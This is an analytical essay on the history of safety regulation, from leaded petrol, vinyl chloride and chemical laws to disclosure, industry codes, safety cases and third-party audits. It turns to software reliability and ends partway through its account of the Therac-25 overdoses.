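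Two other changes helped end the use of leaded petrol. In 1975 carmakers began widely fitting catalytic converters to meet new limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins these converters, so the cars needed unleaded petrol. In 1976 a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduce lead in petrol on evidence of a significant risk, without proof that exhaust had already harmed particular people. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales. Kehoe's promise to stop when someone proved harm had meant little while the company that made the lead additive paid for most of the research.

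### Vinyl chloride in 1974

In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer so rare that several cases in one factory could hardly be chance. The plant turned vinyl chloride, a gas, into the plastic PVC. An Italian laboratory had already found the same cancer in rats that breathed the gas. American manufacturers had known of the Italian results for about a year, but they had agreed with European companies to keep the results confidential, so regulators could not consider them.

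The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits for American workplaces, at the time allowed 500 parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air (ppm). It issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April and then proposed allowing no detectable level. In October it settled on 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

The industry objected that the evidence was inconclusive and, more often, that plants could not comply. *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, compiled by the campaign group Cry Wolf Project, includes a statement by the Society of the Plastics Industry that none of its members could operate under the limit government scientists had recommended. Hooker Chemical said it could not run its plants with no detectable vinyl chloride. Both forecasts concerned proposals stricter than the final limit of 1 ppm, so the industry's later compliance with that limit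 does not refute them. But another statement in the collection called anything below 50 ppm all but impossible and "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". In court the industry also argued that levels below 10 ppm were not technically feasible.

In January 1975 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld OSHA's limit on vinyl chloride. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* notes that the judges stressed the danger to 6,500 workers and dealt almost cursorily with whether industry could comply. They ruled that OSHA could require controls that no plant yet had if it had enough evidence that industry could develop them. Rules that do this are called technology-forcing, and this one was also performance-based.

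Twenty years later, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, compared the forecasts with what happened. The main industries complied within 18 months. They sealed leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated some of the work. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, new technology also let companies stop sending people into the reactors to clean them by hand.

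Some vinyl chloride always remains in newly made PVC and escapes later. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a process that stripped the gas out, which reduced exposure and improved production. This was the most useful invention, and nobody had foreseen it. OSHA's consultant had forecast a total cost of about $1 billion, but the Office of Technology Assessment put actual spending at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of that. Prices rose and the industry lost some capacity, but both effects were modest.

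The consultant had also thought the limit infeasible, so self-interest does not fully explain the error. Compliance was also imperfect. A survey for NIOSH, the federal institute that studies workplace hazards, found that operators, loaders and laboratory technicians at plants that made the gas were breathing more than 1 ppm, and air samples at one plant reached nearly 85 ppm. The survey dates from the 1970s, so some of the plants may still have been installing controls. The effect on deaths took much longer to appear, because this cancer typically develops decades after exposure begins.

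### Predicted and actual costs

People who think industry always exaggerates often cite vinyl chloride, so it should be compared with less famous cases. The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with results for eight OSHA standards. For cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs, OSHA expected its 1978 limits to cost the textile industry $280 million a year. They cost about $83 million, because mills were already buying faster machines to compete with foreign companies, and the new machines also produced less dust. The share of textile workers with crippling lung disease fell from 20% to about 1%.

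Also in 1978, OSHA cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. It gave secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old batteries, five years to comply, expecting them to rebuild their plants around new processes. The only American smelter that used one of these processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process never reached the market. By 1994 most smelters had still not met even the old limit, and they relied mainly on respirators, protective clothing and washing. The people who said that smelters could not meet the standard by redesigning their plants were largely right, at least for the first sixteen years.

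The standards that OSHA had judged feasible usually proved feasible, and several cost much less than it had forecast. OSHA had a legal reason to forecast high costs. It had to convince a court that companies could comply, which was easier if it assumed they would use familiar equipment such as fans and enclosures. A court would not have accepted an engineer's hunch that somebody would invent a better process.

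Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked at more environmental and workplace rules and could compare forecasts of total direct cost with later estimates for 25 of them. The forecast was too high for 12 of the 25 and too low for 6. Most of these forecasts came from regulators, so they provide little direct evidence of how much companies exaggerate.

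A rule can also cost less than forecast because it achieves less than promised. Suppose a regulator expects factories to remove 100 tons of a pollutant at $1,000 a ton, for a total of $100,000. If they remove only 60 tons at that price, they spend $60,000. The forecast exceeded the actual cost by two thirds, even though the regulator was right about the cost per ton. Harrington and colleagues found that such shortfalls explained many of the overestimates. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a later set of reviews in which regulators had overestimated benefits by at least a quarter for 10 of 22 rules and underestimated them for 6.

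Some surveys divide each forecast by the actual cost and average the ratios, which can also mislead. If a regulator forecasts $100 million and the true cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, the forecast is right on average. But the two ratios are 2 and 0.67, and their average of 1.33 makes it look as if the regulator tends to overestimate by a third.

These questions would be easier to settle if regulators routinely checked their forecasts. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment was surprised by how little anyone knew about the results of OSHA's rules. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, note that every administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to re-examine old rules, but agencies have rarely calculated what the rules actually cost and achieved. The evidence justifies some scepticism when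 an industry says a limit is impossible, but regulators still have to check, as the smelters show.

### Two laws for the burden of proof

OSHA's limits applied to workplaces. Congress gave the EPA power over most other uses of industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, but the act let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome remedy that would be adequate. The EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but it generally had to show first that the chemical might pose such a risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, so it often needed data before it could require a company to produce any.

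A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance, but it did not have to run any safety tests first. Only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test results. If the EPA did nothing within the 90 days, production could begin.

Asbestos was the major test of the law. Its dangers were among the best understood of any industrial material, and in 1989, after ten years of preparation, the EPA issued a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products. In 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the rule because the EPA had not shown that weaker measures, such as labels or controlled use, would be inadequate for each product. The court also objected that some of the bans would cost tens of millions of dollars for each life saved, which was a fair objection for some products. But ruling out every weaker measure would have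 been hard for any chemical, and the EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power until 2019.

The European Union took a different approach with its REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in 2007. One of its articles is titled "No data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information about its properties. Companies that make or import larger amounts must supply more information. The duty covers old chemicals as well as new ones, though companies had until 2018 to finish registering the old ones.

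For most substances, REACH puts only part of the burden of proof on companies. That burden has two parts, the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade someone with it. Companies have the first duty for every registered substance, but the second for only about 60 especially hazardous ones, which they may use only with special permission. For any other substance, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk before they restrict it. In 2023, for example, five European countries proposed restricting some 10,000 PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", and the agency's committees were still assessing the proposal at the start of 2026.

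This division fits the EU's approach to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, explain that the European Commission's guidance lets authorities decide who must supply the missing evidence. The Wingspread Statement, written at a meeting of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, instead puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Garnett and Parsons reviewed fifteen EU laws and court decisions and found that legislators had not followed the Commission's guidance consistently, though judges had come closer.

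The two systems produced very different amounts of public information. In 1998 the EPA looked at nearly 3,000 chemicals that American companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full set of basic toxicity results for only 7% and no basic results at all for 43%. A voluntary programme then filled many of the gaps, but by the mid-2000s the EPA had used its legal powers to require tests on fewer than 200 chemicals. By the 2018 deadline companies had registered about 21,500 substances under REACH, and anyone can look up much of what they submitted. (American inventories of what factories release, and the industry's own safety code, came from a separate effort after 1984.)

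The number of registrations overstates what people know, because companies write their own files and have an interest in keeping them cheap. A German government review found in 2018 that about a third of the files it checked for high-volume chemicals lacked required information. The EU later raised the share of files that the agency must check from 5% to 20%. REACH has still made companies disclose far more than the American law did, but I know of no comparison that estimates how many illnesses it has prevented.

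Congress reformed the American law in 2016. The EPA no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome one, and it must judge whether a risk is unreasonable before it considers cost. It must also keep at least twenty high-priority chemicals under review, with deadlines, and decide whether each new chemical is safe enough before anyone makes it. The reform also made it easier for the EPA to order tests. But the EPA still has to show that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk, so Congress shifted the burden of proof for existing chemicals much less than the EU did.

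In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that Americans still imported, with long phase-outs for some uses. In 2025 it announced it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the idea within weeks. That September it proposed judging each use of a chemical separately instead of the chemical as a whole, which would let it declare some uses safe while restricting others. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on a draft bill to amend the law again. The European Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH in 2025, but its internal review board rejected the supporting analysis and the plan slipped into 2026.

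### Counting false alarms

A law that lets regulators act on incomplete evidence will sometimes restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to find out how often this had happened. They collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and websites and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", defined as at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. To judge the science, they looked first at international reviews, then national ones, then journal articles.

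| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four false alarms was saccharin, which had to carry a warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism did not seem to apply to people. Another was food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to approve. The other two were government programs rather than restrictions on a product. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to guard against a crop disease, which did much less damage than the department feared. In 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that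 never came, and some of them developed a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published an earlier version of the review as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea but objected that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real. Regulators often assume the worst plausible exposure to be cautious, and Cox says that the review treated such assumptions as measurements and some statistical associations between a substance and a disease as proof of cause. The Scientific Alliance, writing for the Cambridge Network, complained that the definition was narrow and that the review left genetically modified crops among the undecided cases. It also wrongly claimed that the review left the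 MMR vaccine undecided, when the review lists it as an alarm that no government acted on.

Hansen and Tickner admit that their sorting was partly subjective and that others might count differently. The count depends most on who bears the burden of proof. They called an alarm false only if they were highly confident that the risk did not exist, so they did not count the 32 undecided cases as false alarms. Kehoe would have required proof that the risk did exist. By his standard, any of the 32 in which a government had acted would also be a false alarm, and the total could rise from 4 to as many as 36.

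The list also cannot show how often precaution goes wrong, or whether false alarms are rarer than missed dangers, because it contains only cases that critics had chosen to complain about. The review appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose other chapters, including one on leaded petrol, are mostly about dangers that governments recognised too late.

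## Disclosure, industry codes, safety cases and audits from 1984

Laws on which chemicals a company may sell do not prevent leaks at the plants that make them. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people.

Chemical plants are hard to cover with one rulebook. One plant separates oxygen from air and releases almost nothing harmful, while another uses dangerous solvents to turn wood pulp into fibres. A rule detailed enough to prevent a leak at the fibre plant would be useless at the oxygen plant. The claim that no single measure fits all uses was therefore largely right here. In the years around Bhopal, governments and companies tried four answers that did not need a common rulebook. They published what each plant released, let an industry write its own code, made operators argue in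 writing that their installations were safe, and sent in auditors. (Some of these answers have since reappeared in proposals for AI.)

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986 Congress required American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals and told the EPA to publish the figures. These became the Toxics Release Inventory, the first record of its kind. A factory has to report if it has at least ten full-time employees and in one year makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds of it.

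The law set no limit on releases. Congress relied on public reaction to the figures. Neighbours could complain, journalists could name the worst polluters, and investors could sell their shares. Officials could publish a plant's total releases without understanding how the plant worked.

The EPA released the first national figures in 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined how journalists and investors responded. It measured investors' response with an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return expected from the rest of the market's performance. If a company worth $1 billion was expected to gain 0.5% that day but gained only 0.1%, the news cost its shareholders 0.4%, or $4 million. Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. Newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported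 more pollution.

These losses show that investors learned something new, so the inventory did reduce information asymmetry, but they do not show that anyone polluted less. Two other economists, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, came closer to showing that in 1997, when they found that companies whose shares had fallen sharply later cut their reported emissions. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that the stock market's response varied between them.

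Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and in 2000 the EPA described a broad consensus that publishing the figures had led industry to act. This is hard to test because there was no earlier trend to compare with the fall, factories nationwide began reporting in the same year, and Congress tightened the law on toxic air pollutants in 1990. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui examines whether disclosure caused the fall at oil refineries and points out that the existing evidence came mainly from share prices. A refinery that installs equipment to meet an ordinary air-pollution limit may also cut its toxic releases, and the inventory records the cut whatever its cause.

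Critics also object that firms changed their reporting more than their emissions. The law let factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a company could lower its total by changing its method of calculation. It could also switch to an unlisted chemical or keep its use of a listed one just below the reporting threshold. In 2006 Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies had reported. Emissions therefore probably fell by less than the reports showed, although nobody has shown that the whole reported drop came from changes in reporting.

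### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so careful companies shared the blame for careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Although the association had begun in 1872 to protect its members from government regulation, the companies adopted the code to repair their reputation, and they did not need to claim that outsiders could not understand a chemical plant.

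*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) described the code and tested its effect on pollution. The code had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, and it worked like a management-based rule without a regulator. For example, it required members to keep reducing waste but set no amount. A company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each year members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of sanctions, because it often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

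The Toxics Release Inventory made it possible to check whether members became cleaner. King and Lenox used its figures for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its danger, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The trigger is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry:

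relative emissions = actual emissions − (a + b₁ × size + b₂ × size²)

They estimated a, b₁ and b₂ separately for each branch and year. A positive result means a plant was dirtier than expected for its size and products. They scored each company by averaging its plants' results, giving larger plants more weight.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies at the start, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. A stricter test compared each company with itself over time, which removed any permanent difference between members and non-members. In that test, the effect of membership was too small to distinguish from chance, but the estimate relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study gives good reason to doubt that the code made members improve faster, but only weak reason to think it slowed them down.

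Members did become cleaner, and the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. After 1990, however, non-members began to improve faster while members kept their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn campaigners' and customers' attention to companies outside it. They also suspect that some companies joined for protection, since membership made a dirty company look clean and nobody checked whether it followed the code. It is also possible that members only looked worse because they reported their releases more carefully.

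The study measured routine releases, not accidents like Bhopal, and a code could prevent explosions while doing little about everyday pollution. In 2013 the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran reported evidence that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants, so the whole programme should not be judged by the emissions study alone.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply to the criticism. A representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme that third parties would verify.

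### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies had already built a stricter scheme. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, and it grades what they find. Chief executives see how their plants compare, but the public does not see the reports.

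The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. This claim is harder to test than the one about Responsible Care, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no outsiders to compare them with. The institute had more force than Responsible Care. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that it had fewer members and that regulation limited competition among them, which made it easier to share information. The members also had more to lose from one another's mistakes, since a second meltdown anywhere might have closed all their plants.

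Above all, the institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, the institute gave the commission its own assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered it to shut down. Operators knew that if they ignored the institute, the commission could step in.

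King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. An industry that offers a code in place of a regulator may therefore be proposing to remove one of the pressures that make such codes work.

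### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump whose safety valve had been removed for checking and replaced with a metal disc. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* explains that the workers did not know this, because of failures in the shift handover and in the permit system that should have kept the pump out of use. Gas leaked and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 men.

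Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. The platform's operator, Occidental, had faced prosecution after an earlier death in which the permit system had also broken down. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. There were also few inspectors. The opposition's energy spokesman told Parliament that there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations (Hansard, 1990). Some of the old system's weakness therefore came from a shortage of staff rather than the complexity of the platforms.

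A prominent industry representative made the complexity argument at the inquiry, telling Cullen of a "fundamental belief that safety cannot be legislated", while accepting that the law should set minimum standards. Cullen largely agreed, but concluded that if officials could not write down how to make every platform safe, each operator should have to show that its own platform was safe before running it. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. It moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, and made safety cases compulsory in regulations that took effect in 1993.

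In a safety case, an operator lists the ways a major accident could happen on one installation and estimates how likely each is and how many people it would kill. It then describes the equipment and procedures that guard against these accidents, the refuge where the crew would shelter and how they would escape. It must also show that its management will keep all this working and that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

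Suppose an operator expects a gas fire beside the living quarters once in 500 years and thinks it would kill twenty people, an average of 0.04 deaths a year. A fire wall that halved the number of deaths would save 0.02 lives a year, or half a life over twenty-five years. The operator must build the wall unless it costs far more than that saving could justify. Whether the wall is required therefore depends heavily on the estimate of once in 500 years, so someone other than the operator needs to examine that estimate.

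The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how its specialists assessed safety cases. Operators submitted 216 cases for existing installations by the November 1993 deadline. When an assessor found a problem, HSE sent the operator a formal note. A note at the highest level meant HSE would reject the case unless the operator resolved the problem, and one at the next level meant it might. By March 1995 HSE had sent 13 notes of the first kind and 575 of the second. After November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case.

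Some notes led to real changes. The operator of a floating platform replaced six mooring lines, and the owner of a drilling rig agreed to protect the route to the lifeboats from heat. Another owner could not show that the risks on its rig were tolerable and stopped offering it for work in Britain. But in the sample HSE analysed, only about 10% of notes produced a tangible safety improvement. Operators answered the rest by clarifying their argument or supplying more information. HSE argued that operators had already fixed many problems because they knew an assessor would read the case, which is plausible, though counting notes cannot confirm it.

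HSE also compared the risks that operators had calculated for 13 installations before and after their planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of this reduction, and the other ten installations accounted for only about half a death a year. These figures are predictions from the safety cases, and HSE said the regulations were probably not the only cause of the improvement. Of 21 companies in a survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others gave more credit to Cullen's report.

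The new regime had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers generally supported it but complained about paperwork, and some feared that new supporting regulations would bring back prescriptive rules. Drilling companies said a system designed in response to a fire on a large production platform did not suit their rigs. Among offshore workers, 72% said safety cases made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, which suggests that many had little part in writing one.

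No British installation has since had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if such disasters happened once every twenty years on average, there would be about a one-in-six chance of going this long without one.

The best-known safety case to fail was for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that had been in service for more than thirty years. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had completed the safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the accident for the government, reported in 2009 that the case had missed the probable cause of the fire, which was fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long,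 and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. They left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser supported the case without properly checking it.

HSE could refuse to let a platform operate, and its assessors worked for neither the operator nor the customer. The Nimrod had no such outside regulator. A safety case suits a complicated and unusual machine because the operator can base its argument on that machine's details, but the same freedom lets a careless operator write a long document to justify a conclusion it has already reached. The value of a safety case depends on a reader who knows enough to find the gaps and has the power to stop the operation.

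### Auditors in Gujarat

Regulators who cannot check every plant themselves often rely on third-party audits. The plant usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the customer. The American steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a similar incentive because they competed for owners' five-dollar fees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's more polluting plants to hire an approved auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Plants typically paid the auditor about 24,000 rupees. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost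 about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the board and included all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed such an audit. They randomly assigned about half to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the existing ones.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
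| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements (back-checks) | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Engineering colleges did the back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, they also measured pollution at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the pollution the plants released.

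The results for dust from boiler chimneys show how the false reporting worked. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and put 73% of all plants in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. Auditors had apparently chosen numbers low enough to pass and high enough to look real.

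The new rules, which gave auditors less reason to lie, reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not merely due to better auditors taking part.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings normally vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants also influence the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

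The worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties explain this. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but in most cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, it either threatened closure or had the plant's power cut off. An honest report was therefore a serious threat only to plants far over the limit.

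The trial is strong evidence that auditors whom plants choose and pay can mislead a regulator badly, and that a regulator can correct much of this without inspecting every plant itself. It does not show that payment alone caused the problem, because the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them, what they were paid and how their work was checked, all at once. Each change probably needed the others. For example, auditors on a fixed fee from a central fund could still have skipped the measurements if nobody was going to repeat them. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus helped.

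The method is also easier to use for measuring smoke than for judging how well a company manages safety. A second engineer can check the first's reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but experts who disagree about a company's safety management have no such reading to check. Where auditors need a long time to understand a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for several years instead of one.

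In 2015 Gujarat adopted fixed fees and random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that leaves neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice. Later evidence on how well the audits work is less encouraging. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India examined audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on 26 plants, including power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the trial. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, it found that only six reports had calculated the total amount of air pollution, five of them incorrectly. Some readings did not match the board's own inspections or its continuous monitors, and the public could not see the reports.

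The national auditor found that the board was not following up obvious gaps. It did not repeat the measurements at the plants, so its findings do not show whether plant auditors had gone back to inventing numbers. The state government abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018. In 2007–08 the board analysed about two samples for every plant permit in force under the main pollution laws, but by 2019–20 it analysed fewer than one. The trial had succeeded with back-checks and a regulator that punished the worst polluters, both of which need staff.

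## Software from 1985: defects, liability and systems simple enough to check

Computer programs are harder to check than smoke readings, because a program that handles a million inputs correctly may fail on the next one. Software makers have long said that defects are therefore inevitable, and for large programs they are right. They have used this argument to disclaim responsibility for the damage defects cause. Regulators of dangerous machines have concluded instead that people's lives should not depend on the software alone.

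### Why testing is not enough

Boiler plates corrode and bearings wear, so engineers can estimate how often such parts fail by running many of them until some break. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a fault is in the program from the start and causes an error whenever an input happens to reach it. Every copy has the same fault, so a spare computer running the same program gives no protection against it.

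Leveson recalls in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers could test nearly everything in older electromechanical controls before the machine went into use. Even a modest program has too many possible inputs for that. Suppose a program reads ten on/off switches and three dials with a thousand positions each. The switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations and the dials have a billion, so there are about a trillion in all. At a thousand tests a second, trying each combination once would take 32 years. A fourth dial would raise this to more than 32,000 years. This count also leaves out the order and speed in which someone moves the controls, which can matter a great deal.

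Engineers test software on a sample of inputs and estimate its failure rate. Butler and Finelli calculated the limits of this method. If a flight-control system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, it must run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure in a single copy would take over a million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not shorten the work enough. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding just the last fault that kept each program from meeting this target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

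Engineers can verify lower levels of reliability by testing. If a program runs for 3,000 hours under realistic conditions without failing, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) accepts that measuring reliability will not be practical everywhere, but argues that engineers should do it where they can and describes a case where it is possible.

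Small changes to software can also have large effects. The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) lists software as the cause of 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. In 192 of those 242 cases, the makers had introduced the fault while changing a product already on sale. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that made its program look for a 21st item of data when there were only 20, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

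### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one it used for electron treatment. A metal target turned this beam into X-rays, and a filter spread and weakened them. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous overdose.

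The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam in such cases. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) found that one programmer had written the software over several years, with very little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. The company later said it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, meaning hours of use. Even with no failures, 2,700 hours would have supported a claimed failure rate no better than about one in 900 hours.

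AECL installed eleven of the machines. In June 1985 one of them badly burned a woman in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and the company's engineers said that was impossible. After another overdose that July in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switches and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The next patient was burned in Yakima, Washington, in December. Leveson and Turner recount that AECL told the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's staff had also taken the claimed safety improvement as a reason to rule out the machine as the cause.

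In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time the program did not detect changes to the prescription. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose lower than prescribed. Operators were used to harmless error messages (another clinic sometimes saw forty in a day), so she pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, but later simulations suggested the actual dose was 16,500 to 25,000.

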